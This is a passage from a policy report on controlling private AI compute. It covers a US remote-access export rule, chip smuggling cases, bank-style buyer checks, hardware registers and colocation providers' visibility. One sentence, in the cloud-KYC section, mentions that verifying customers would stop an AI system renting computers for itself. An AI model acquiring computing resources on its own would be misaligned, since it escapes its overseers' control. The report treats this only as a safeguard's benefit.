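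A Chinese company can still rent a server abroad and run a leading open model on it without bringing the data centre under the new end-use control. BIS presents the rule as a limit on computing power for "training or running" advanced models, but it affects running them only for industrial-scale customers. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm SemiAnalysis's work on the rule, reports that Chinese laboratories may move their training home and keep running inference overseas.

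### Does BIS have the authority?

Congress gave BIS its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Computing time is a service rather than an item. When a researcher in Shanghai uses a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is, and in opinions from 2009 and 2014 BIS treated such remote use as outside its rules. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing this position considerably without abandoning it.

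The case for the rule is that it applies to hardware. BIS could already restrict a shipment because of what the recipient would do with it, as it does with equipment that could help build missiles, and renting out computing is one possible use. This argument works well for new sales, but less well when a data centre already owns the chips and takes on another customer. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that taking on the customer causes a transfer. An opponent could reply that this turns every rental contract into an export and gives BIS a power over services that Congress never granted.

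Morrison Foerster also says that several of BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers are "contestable". Operators who relied on the old opinions could face penalties for deals they believed were lawful.

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, courts have to decide such questions without deferring to the agency. But Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court, and a company that depends on BIS for licences has a reason not to sue it. The rule may therefore remain in force for a long time before a court decides whether it is valid.

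The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The officials who have to interpret the rule may therefore know less about what its drafters meant, though this doesn't make the rule unlawful.

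Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. In mid-November, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) still described a related bill as pending in the Senate. Opponents can cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power, but the evidence is weak because legislators often confirm an existing power to end a dispute about it.

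A separate bill introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Neither bill targets owners who use their own machines on their own premises.

### What Nvidia has promised to check

Nvidia warned its customers about the remote access rule within a day of its release, and at the end of November announced a larger compliance programme. It will apply the rule worldwide, continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board. It will also require foreign "neoclouds", young cloud companies specialising in renting out accelerators, to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Nvidia supports legislation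 to give the remote access rule a firmer legal basis. Two weeks before announcing the programme, it set up a board committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts.

These commitments are more serious than a tick-box on an order form, because a visit after delivery can reveal that servers are missing, which paperwork at the time of sale cannot do. The company also has information that a customs officer lacks, such as serial numbers, repair requests and the order history of every large customer.

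But Nvidia made the commitments under pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that, Stan reports, US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. The board said input from the US government had left it confident that Huang posed no national security risk. He still faces a series of investigations, according to Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*.

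The programme is also too new to judge. Nvidia already visited customers before November, and chips still reached China. A better test will be whether Nvidia cancels profitable orders because of what its staff find. Most private operators would notice little of this, because the strictest new requirement applies to companies that rent out computing and because many private owners buy from a server maker or reseller.

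### How many chips got through?

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from press investigations, market evidence and assumptions about how much those sources missed.

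In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. At about $500,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that minimum is 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. If trade continued at the same pace, the minimum for a year would be 64,000 chips, which is less than half of Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 but well above their lower bound.

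AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. How many chips that represents depends on the model. It would be 1.2 million at 1.25 kilowatts per H100, Sastry and colleagues' figure, or about 790,000 at the 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator of a GB300 rack. Either number is several times the median estimate for 2024, but the comparison is loose because that estimate counts chips in a single year, while the SemiAnalysis figure adds up electrical power.

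Whether such numbers mean the controls have failed depends on what the controls were meant to do. When the US government signalled at the end of 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, Chinese companies ordered more than two million for 2026, according to Reuters. The estimated 140,000 chips smuggled each year is small compared with that demand. If that estimate is right, the controls kept Chinese companies from getting most of the chips they wanted, and those that got them had to deal with smugglers and do without a warranty. If the SemiAnalysis figure is closer to the truth, the controls blocked far fewer chips.

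The same leak matters far more for small deployments. At eight chips per server, 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers, and even the lower bound of 10,000 would fill 1,250. A control that stops nine chips out of ten can seriously delay a company that needs 100,000, but a buyer who needs eight and can pay a premium will probably still find them.

### Who was caught?

American prosecutors have brought a series of cases since 2025, and most involve intermediaries. The charges described here were allegations when prosecutors announced them.

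In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company founded shortly after the first controls. Prosecutors alleged that it had sent restricted accelerators towards China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 until July 2025. If so, the shipments continued for almost three years before anyone was arrested.

Four people were charged in Florida that November. They had allegedly bought and exported chips through a Tampa company that had "Realtor" in its name but never sold any property. According to the indictment, two shipments containing 400 Nvidia A100s reached China, and officers stopped two later ones. An estate agency ordering hundreds of data-centre accelerators should be a clear red flag to a seller, but one of the defendants ran the Alabama electronics business that allegedly supplied the chips, and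 that business was allegedly part of the scheme.

In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The owner admitted to falsifying paperwork about what the goods were and who would receive them. The guilty pleas make this case stronger evidence than the others.

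In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a major maker of AI servers, and two other people connected with the company. They did not charge Supermicro itself. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to divert them to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of spring 2025. At $500,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers with a total of 40,000 accelerators, more than a quarter of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a whole year.

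According to the indictment, the conspirators set up non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors after the real servers were gone. An inspector who only counts machines during a site visit could be fooled this way, and would have to test them or check their identity electronically to detect the replicas.

Sellers, including large, established ones, can also face heavy penalties for ignoring who their customers really are. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip-design tools rather than accelerators or servers, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

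These cases are better evidence of how diversion happens than of how often it happens. They include only schemes that prosecutors discovered, and prosecutors tend to pursue those with large sums and documents they can show a jury. A buyer who carries one or two servers across a border may never come to their attention.

### Too few inspectors

BIS has a small staff for the amount of trade it oversees. Grunewald and Fist found that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which much of the suspected smuggling passes. In China, American officials can carry out checks only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

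BIS carried out just over 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 financial year, covering all the goods it controls, including aircraft parts, machine tools and laboratory equipment. If it had devoted every check to AI and inspected one server each time, it would have seen fewer than a tenth of the 17,500 servers in the median smuggling estimate. One visit can cover a whole data centre, so BIS could check a larger share of the servers at large sites, but not of those scattered among small buyers.

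Congress has since raised BIS's budget by about a quarter, to $235 million, for the 2026 financial year. But the new rule also adds to its work by requiring it to process licences for five more countries, read the reports on American companies' exports to them, and decide by February which existing data centres may keep their Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of that may be business the rule was meant to stop, and some may be lawful trade waiting for a decision from BIS.

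### Sellers as gatekeepers

Export controls define a reasonably clear offence, which a general duty to watch for dangerous AI would not. The seller can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), look up a country on a list and search company registers for the buyer's parent company. These checks concern facts about the product and buyer that exist before delivery. Sellers do worse when the rule depends on later events, such as a resale or a new customer in the buyer's data centre.

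Hardware sellers are also unusual gatekeepers because they profit from the sale. In explaining why relying on gatekeepers is attractive, Laidlaw assumes a third party that usually gains nothing from the misconduct, like a bank that earns a small fee on a suspicious transfer. A distributor that refuses a $50 million order loses the whole sale, perhaps to a less careful competitor. Heavy penalties can make refusal worthwhile for a company with a reputation and large assets to lose. They do less to deter a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name, or an employee whose pay depends on revenue.

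For these reasons the duty works best near the top of the supply chain. Nvidia sells directly to a limited number of large customers and partners, can afford investigators, and would be badly hurt by losing the government's trust. Each resale moves the chip to a firm that knows less about its origin and has less to lose. The government can make Nvidia answer for its partners' conduct to some extent, for instance by making supply conditional on records of where each server went, but even a perfect record becomes out of date when an owner sells a server without telling anyone.

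Sellers can limit how much restricted computing power a company or country accumulates, but they cannot reliably stop a determined buyer from getting a single server. Sellers' current duties cover where the hardware goes, who owns the buyer and a short list of forbidden uses. A private operator in a permitted country who passes those checks can run any open model on the machine without telling the seller what it is for.

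## Could hardware buyers be identified as bank customers are?

Banks must identify their customers, including domestic ones, while chip exporters have few duties concerning domestic buyers. These know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to stop money laundering. Researchers and the US government have proposed similar rules for firms that rent out computing power. However, a server seller may deal with a buyer only once, whereas a bank deals with its customers for years.

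### How a bank checks a customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, take American banking as their model. A bank there works through five steps:

1. It identifies the customer. A person gives a name, address, date of birth and identity number, and a company supplies its registration documents.
2. It finds the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The usual test is a stake of at least 25%, or substantial control.
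3. It rates the risk, and asks more questions of customers who handle a lot of cash or have ties to certain countries.
4. It monitors the account, mostly with software that looks for unusual payments.
5. It reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, without telling the customer.

Suppose a furniture importer tells its bank to expect about $50,000 a month. One week it receives $900,000 from companies unrelated to furniture and sends the money abroad the same day. The bank's software flags the transfers, an employee asks for invoices, and the bank files a report if the answers make no sense. None of the documents the importer supplied when it opened the account would have revealed this activity. A server seller could copy the checks a bank makes when opening an account, but it has no account to monitor after delivery.

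### What the checks cost and achieve

Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial firms spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. LexisNexis sells compliance products, and the figures cover more than know-your-customer checks. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, so the estimate for US firms is nearly 180 times the agency's budget.

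Small firms spend a larger share of their budgets on these duties. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined 11 banks in 2020. The three smallest spent about 2% of their operating expenses on these duties, and the three largest spent less than 1%.

Most bank alerts lead to no known follow-up by investigators. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4% of the reports. Applied to all 19 banks, that rate would mean a follow-up on roughly one alert in 600. It may understate how often reports are used, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The GAO estimated that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank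 reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

Anti-money-laundering rules seem to have little effect on crime. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, compared the criminal money that governments recover with estimates of the total, and concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. This may understate the benefit because nobody can count the crimes that the rules deterred, but it gives little reason to expect KYC to find many unknown offenders.

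Identity checks also depend on the firm that makes them. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms worldwide that set up companies for clients. Of those that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all.

Whether banks comply with reporting rules depends partly on enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

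### The proposals for cloud firms

Egan and Heim wanted cloud firms to run bank-style checks on their largest customers. They suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the checks would apply to only a handful of customers. A cloud firm would use its billing records to track each customer's total computing use. It would issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks.

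The firm would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim add that checking that the customer is a real legal entity would also stop an AI system from renting computers for itself. Their proposal does not cover inference. Ansari explains that the scheme would not transfer easily to inference because training customers are few and sign up for long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, often generated by software.

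The US government proposed a broader rule in January 2024. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented processing, storage or networks) to verify every foreign customer, however little the customer used. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have needed these details from Americans too, to tell who was foreign, but would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the 25% test. Providers would also have had to report whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

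The definition of the service included a "bare metal" server that one customer rents whole, but only if somebody else controlled the underlying hardware. A company running AI privately would therefore have faced an identity check if it rented a server, but not if it bought the same one.

Several respondents supported the aim but not the method. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, backed the identity checks but wanted BIS to hold off on the AI reports until allies adopted similar rules. ITIF, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. One industry objection was that it is difficult to know what customers train. i2Coalition asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely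 on customers' certifications about their models.

BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the AI reports were based, but BIS could still revive the identity checks separately because they were based on an order he signed in January 2021. The remote access rule of November 2026 restricts foreign data centres' hardware but does not create a general identity check for cloud customers.

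### How close the chip rules come

Chip exporters already do much of what a bank does when it opens an account. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025), BIS told them to ask new customers for a business licence, the location of their ultimate parent company, the installation address and the intended use. A customer who plans to resell should name the next buyer.

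Some of the warning signs would identify a private operator. One is an order too large for personal use that gives a home address and no other place of use. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the machines. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, or about 70 of the 140-kilowatt racks described earlier.

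| Step | Bank | Chip exporter | Seller to a domestic buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Required | Expected | Whatever the seller needs for the invoice |
| Find the owners | People with 25% or control | Parent company's headquarters | No general duty |
| Rate the risk | Required | Check for red flags | Check for signs of illegal export |
| Monitor afterwards | Required | No general duty | No general duty |
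| Report suspicions | Required | No general duty, but the seller must not proceed with a sale it knows is illegal | No general duty |

BIS checks ownership mainly to learn which country a company belongs to, while a bank checks it to learn which people are behind the company. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose bringing the two checks closer in high-risk cases by having exporters collect the names of major shareholders and executives, and use specialised software to search corporate records for links to blacklisted companies. They rate the likely effectiveness as medium, because the software depends on the quality of its data and the check cannot track a chip after export.

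BIS sometimes requires the buyer to carry out KYC as well. For example, Chinese buyers of H200-class chips must screen their remote users. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires the exporter to give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These checks only help if the buyer lets others use its machines, since a company that keeps its server to itself has no customers to check.

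### Moving the scheme from renting to selling

Egan and Heim prefer controls on renting computing power, because a cloud firm can end the service but nobody can recall an exported chip. They leave open whether to include hardware sellers, but think this would probably need new legal authority.

A scheme for identifying buyers would need a register that later owners keep up to date. Sastry and colleagues describe one in which producers, sellers and resellers report transfers of chips destined for AI supercomputers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every chip above a performance threshold when it is made, then record its owners, declared uses and transfers, which would cover even a single private server.

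The first choice is the size of purchase that triggers registration. For inference, accelerator memory is a better measure than calculation speed, because it determines which models the buyer can load. The table compares three possible thresholds for one buyer's purchases over twelve months.

| Threshold | Smallest AI purchase it would catch | Other buyers it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP, as in the remote access rule | Three GB300 racks | Almost none |
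| 1,000 GB of accelerator memory | One server with eight H200s | A studio with 32 high-end gaming cards, or an office with eight 128 GB workstations |
| 100 GB of accelerator memory | One 128 GB workstation | Anyone who buys four such gaming cards |

The middle threshold is the most reasonable because it catches the compressed copy of Kimi K3 that fits on eight H200s but leaves hobbyists alone. However, it would soon be outdated. If a model half that size became equally capable, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 500 GB to catch it, which would also catch more studios and offices. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of their threshold for similar reasons.

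At that size, the seller would record:

- the buyer's legal name, registration number and beneficial owners
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the serial number of each accelerator
- whether the buyer plans to use the machine, resell it or rent it out.

The seller could verify most of this, but not the buyer's plans. Asking for a detailed purpose would add little, because nearly any company could believably answer "internal document search", and the seller would have no way of finding out if the use later changed. Even for exports, Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to checks of a buyer's declared use against its line of business.

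### Resale and repairs

A register is only useful if it tracks each machine when it is resold. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current export rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they knew it would be diverted. There are only a few major distributors, but many small resellers.

Server resales could be registered as car sales are. A car's registered keeper keeps receiving its fines until they report the sale, so they have a reason to report it. Suppose a law firm buys a B300 server and sells it to a broker two years later. The firm would enter the broker's details in the register and remain the registered owner until the broker confirmed the transfer. If the server later turned up in a criminal investigation, the police would start with its registered owner.

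A hardware register would be harder to enforce than vehicle registration, because police can read a number plate on the road but cannot see a server in a locked room. An owner who sells a server for cash without reporting it may never be caught. The register would also initially omit the many machines already in use. The government could require owners to declare them, but those with something to hide would be the least likely to do so.

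Repairs would have to be recorded too. Avellar and Grunewald report that owners replace about nine of every 2,000 controlled chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, one eight-chip server in 28 would get a new chip each year. Unless repairers reported the swaps, more and more of the serial numbers on record for honest owners would be wrong, and inspectors would find it harder to tell those owners from dishonest ones.

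BIS already requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These are large operators with staff for the job, so their experience is weak evidence of how well a small company would cope with similar record-keeping.

### Split purchases

Buyers may try to stay below a threshold by splitting their orders. Bank customers did this after American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the government made deliberate splitting a crime.

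The sale of cold medicines is a closer comparison. Some contain pseudoephedrine, which criminals can turn into methamphetamine. American shops that sell these medicines must check identification, keep a log and limit how much each customer buys, and many states link the logs electronically. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that linked logs could block sales that exceeded a person's limit, but had not reduced the number of drug laboratories. Organisers recruited many buyers who each stayed within the limit.

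Split purchases are a serious problem for a threshold set at a full rack, since a buyer could order several smaller servers from different dealers. They matter less at a threshold of 1,000 GB of memory, because a server with eight H200s is sold as one machine and exceeds that on its own. A buyer could still collect gaming cards or workstations separately, but the links between them would be slower and a very large model would be much harder to run.

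Somebody has to compare dealers' records to add up orders placed with different dealers. Ansari raises the same difficulty for cloud firms, because customers they refuse can spread their work across other providers. Egan and Heim suggest that firms share information, but warn that American competition law may restrict this. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

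If a buyer used several companies, the register would have to match their beneficial owners as well as their names. This became harder in the US in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to FinCEN, a little over a year after the requirement began. Egan and Heim had expected the requirement to help expose shell companies. A server dealer would have to ask domestic buyers who their owners are, and would have no complete official list to check the answers against.

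### Small buyers and data leaks

Most objections about cost depend on the threshold. If a thorough check cost $2,000, it would add 0.4% to the price of a $500,000 server but 50% to that of a $4,000 workstation. Small dealers would suffer more than large ones, as small banks do. The government could reduce the cost by issuing a buyer's certificate that every dealer accepts, so that a company would go through the full check only once.

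A central register would be worth stealing, because thieves could use it to find expensive machines and foreign intelligence services could use it to learn which companies and laboratories had the most computing power. The 1,000 GB threshold would protect most individuals' privacy, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, but would not help companies that regard the size of their AI systems as a trade secret.

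The government could instead leave the detailed records with the sellers, as the United States does with gun sales. Dealers keep the forms, federal law bars a national register of gun owners, and officials trace a weapon by asking the maker, then the distributor, then the shop. The trail often ends at the first retail buyer, because many private resales leave no record. For servers, a central index could hold only each serial number and a code for the firm with the full record. Police would need a warrant to get the buyer's name from that firm.

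But leaving the records with sellers makes split purchases harder to detect. The government would have to decide how much privacy to give up to detect them, and the case for a central database seems weak if the threshold is already low enough to cover a single server.

### How many suspicions would be right?

Suppose 10,000 buyers register in a year and ten of them intend serious misuse. A very good check might flag eight of the ten, along with only 5% of the honest buyers, or about 500. Fewer than 2% of the flagged buyers would then intend serious misuse. These numbers are invented, but any check for a rare offence faces the same problem, and real sellers would have less evidence than this example assumes.

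A seller should therefore not refuse a domestic buyer just because the order looks odd. Refusal makes sense when the seller has a clear fact to check, such as a court order or a blacklist entry. The register would be more useful after a crime, when investigators already have a serial number or a suspect and need to know who bought what.

### Dangerous chemicals and synthetic DNA

Other sellers already screen the buyers of products that have both ordinary and dangerous uses. Under EU Regulation 2019/1148, the public cannot buy certain ingredients for explosives above set concentrations without a licence. When a business orders them, the seller must check its identity, trade and intended use, and keep a record of this information for 18 months. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A chip seller could follow similar procedures, but would have less information for judging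 whether an order is suspicious. A chemical seller knows which quantities a farm or a cleaning company normally needs, whereas a law firm and a criminal group could have equally good reasons to want the same server.

Restricting supply can work, at least for a time. After American authorities acted against two large suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995, the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009, *The War on Drugs*). The price returned to normal within four months, and most other measures had nearly recovered within 18 months as producers found other sources. Nvidia would be harder for chip buyers to replace than a chemical supplier was for drug producers. But chemicals are used up, while a server can work for years and change hands several times.

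DNA suppliers can learn more from an order than sellers of chemicals, chips or servers can. A laboratory sends the genetic sequence it wants made, and the supplier can compare it with those of dangerous viruses and toxins before checking who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members say they account for about 80% of the market, requires both checks.

Even so, DNA screening has performed badly against a determined customer. In a test described in 2024, a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. Because experts designed the orders to deceive suppliers, the test probably overstates how often suppliers miss an ordinary suspicious order.

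Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make short pieces of DNA themselves, so an outside firm no longer sees each request, as with private AI. US government guidance from 2023 asks the makers of these machines to check who buys them and to build in sequence screening, because a check at sale cannot reveal what a laboratory will make later.

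## What can a colocation provider see, and what may it refuse?

A colocation provider is the only supplier that houses a private operator's machines on its own premises. It controls who enters the building, but the servers and everything stored on them belong to the tenant. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines a colocation data centre as one where customers "install and manage" their own equipment. If the provider also supplies the servers, the regulation calls it a "co-hosting" data centre, which is closer to a cloud service.

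### What the provider observes

Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, has a standard contract for public-sector customers in the United States. The customer pays a monthly fee for a licence, not a lease, to use part of a data centre. It installs its own equipment and may not pass the space on without Equinix's written consent. Equinix aims to keep the air between 18 and 27°C and, for a cabinet with two power circuits, to keep power cuts below 26 seconds a month.

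Equinix learns a good deal about its customers. It knows which company signed the order, though a reseller may handle the bills. The customer must keep an up-to-date list of the people allowed into its space, and Equinix controls entry with card readers, biometric scanners and cameras. Customers schedule deliveries through an online portal, and can pay Equinix's technicians to unpack machines or make an inventory. Equinix's *IBX Policies* include one on measuring metered power, so Equinix can track how much electricity a customer uses. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system provides a second, rough measure of it.

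Under the contract, Equinix does not monitor the customer's equipment or the cables it installs between customers and network carriers, and it has no access to the customer's data. It knows that a cable runs from a customer's cage to a particular carrier, but it cannot see what passes along the cable or what software, model or prompts the customer is running.

Some providers also sell internet access and can measure how much data a tenant sends and receives. They learn little from this figure if the tenant's AI works with text. Suppose a tenant fills two racks with 144 accelerators, each as busy as the B300s in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, and every token crosses the network as about four bytes. The traffic would total only 3.5 megabytes per second, about as much as half a dozen people watching high-definition video.

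A cloud provider can close one account and leave the hardware running for others. Hot Aisle, which rents out accelerators, may remove, modify, or intercept and block a customer's content under its *Acceptable Use Policy*. A colocation provider can only cut the power or the network links, which stops everything on those machines, including any payroll system that shares them with the AI model.

Colocation providers are better at noticing whether hardware is still there. A non-working replica, like those alleged in the Supermicro case, draws no power and gives off no heat, so a provider that compared its power and heat readings with the tenant's order would have reason to ask questions. The provider's delivery and entry records could also help Nvidia or BIS work out when a rack left.

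### What the acceptable-use terms allow

Colocation customers usually agree to acceptable-use terms that ban far more than the provider could check. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) prohibits hacking, spam, malware and any other illegal activity, as well as anything that "in Equinix's sole opinion" is likely to harm its business or reputation. Customers are responsible for everyone who uses the service through them. If any of these users breaks the rules, Equinix's remedies include "suspending or terminating the Services".

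Digital Realty is another large provider. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* gives it the same remedies and expressly bans breaches of US or EU export controls. QTS's *Acceptable Use Policy* also requires customers to obey export law, and commits QTS to "cooperate with law enforcement if a criminal violation is suspected". QTS also sells cloud services, and its policy exempts colocation from one rule, on collecting information in its cloud.

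None of the three policies mentions AI models. All of them prohibit a tenant from breaking into other companies' networks, whether it uses an open-weight model or does so by hand. Running a powerful model for lawful work would not violate them unless the provider decided that the publicity would hurt its reputation.

Equinix and Digital Realty both disclaim any obligation to monitor what customers do, but they reserve the right to investigate suspected violations and to disclose the identity of a customer they hold responsible. In practice, someone outside the company usually has to raise the suspicion, through a complaint or a police request.

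Complaints from outsiders can persuade providers to cut off a customer. In November 2008, network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled many of the world's spam-sending computers, after security researchers and a Washington Post journalist showed them evidence. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then returned to its earlier level within about four months. Outsiders could trace the spam because it reached millions of inboxes, but they would have nothing to trace if a model were sorting through stolen documents in a locked cage.

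### What data-centre operators already report

Governments already collect information from data centres, mainly to save energy and prevent outages. The table lists the main European rules and a new law in Singapore.

| Rule | Data centres covered | What the operator must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | At least 500 kW of computing equipment | Report energy, water, waste heat and traffic for the whole site every year | In force |
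| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act | At least 300 kW, as passed | Send similar figures to a national register | Passed in 2023 |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Those that medium-sized or larger firms run for outside customers | Register contact details and internet addresses, manage risks, report significant incidents | In force through national laws |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | At least 1 MW, or 10 MW if only the owner uses it | Register contact details, manage risks, report significant incidents | Still before Parliament |
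| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | About two-thirds of the country's 70 | Obtain a licence and meet security, resilience and energy rules | Passed on 7 October 2026 |

The EU energy report gives the site's location, floor area, operator and a single total for the year's traffic, but doesn't list tenants. Providers may collect figures from their customers through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so the provider need not know which tenant supplied which number. The report has no figure specific to AI. The closest is the combined capacity of the site's servers, part of which a colocation provider may extrapolate. The Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures confidential and publish only totals and averages.

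A draft regulation from the European Commission (2026) would add a label with the data centre's name, operator and location, and a rating for water efficiency. The law firm Philip Lee advises operators to prepare for labels from August 2027. The label would make sites easier to compare but would give the public no information about tenants' computing.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed, went further than the EU by requiring data centres to tell each customer how much energy its equipment used in a year. A German provider should therefore have a figure for every customer. However, that figure goes to the customer, while the register holds information about the data centre.

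Cybersecurity law concerns the safety of the building's own systems. Under the UK Bill, operators would have to give the communications regulator, Ofcom, their name, address and contacts. Ofcom could also demand information, interview staff and enter the premises, according to the UK government's *Data centres* (2026). These strong powers exist to check whether the operator protects its service. An operator would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, follow up within 72 hours, and warn customers likely to have been harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The House of Lords is due to consider the Bill again on 7 December.

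Two changes proposed in 2026 would bring the Bill closer to covering AI. One is an amendment the government tabled on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government plans to add the details in later regulations. The amendment could eventually produce reports about a tenant's AI, but only after an incident.

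Some MPs and peers wanted a legal means of switching off an AI model in an emergency. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)).

Singapore's new law will require major data centres to hold a licence. The law's stated aims are security, resilience and energy efficiency. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a firm's turnover in Singapore. A licence gives the government more influence over operators than a yearly report does, and a future licence condition could require operators to check their tenants.

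### A tenant with two racks

Suppose a biotechnology company wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for its own researchers and asks a provider in Frankfurt to house two racks of 72 GB300s each. Together the racks cost $6 million to $8 million and draw up to 280 kW.

The provider could verify the company's registration and owners with the checks a bank uses. It could see the racks arrive, recognise the hardware model and confirm that they draw about as much power as the company ordered. It would have to take the company's word for which AI model the racks run and why. If the company let outside customers use the machines over the internet, the provider might never learn their names.

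No rule in the table would require the provider to report this tenant for running AI. The tenant's electricity use would just be part of the building's total. US export rules might matter more. The two racks have a combined score of 8.6 million TPP, which is below the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million even if every user worked for a Chinese company. But two such tenants in the same building would reach 17.3 million and exceed the threshold if BIS adds separate tenants together.

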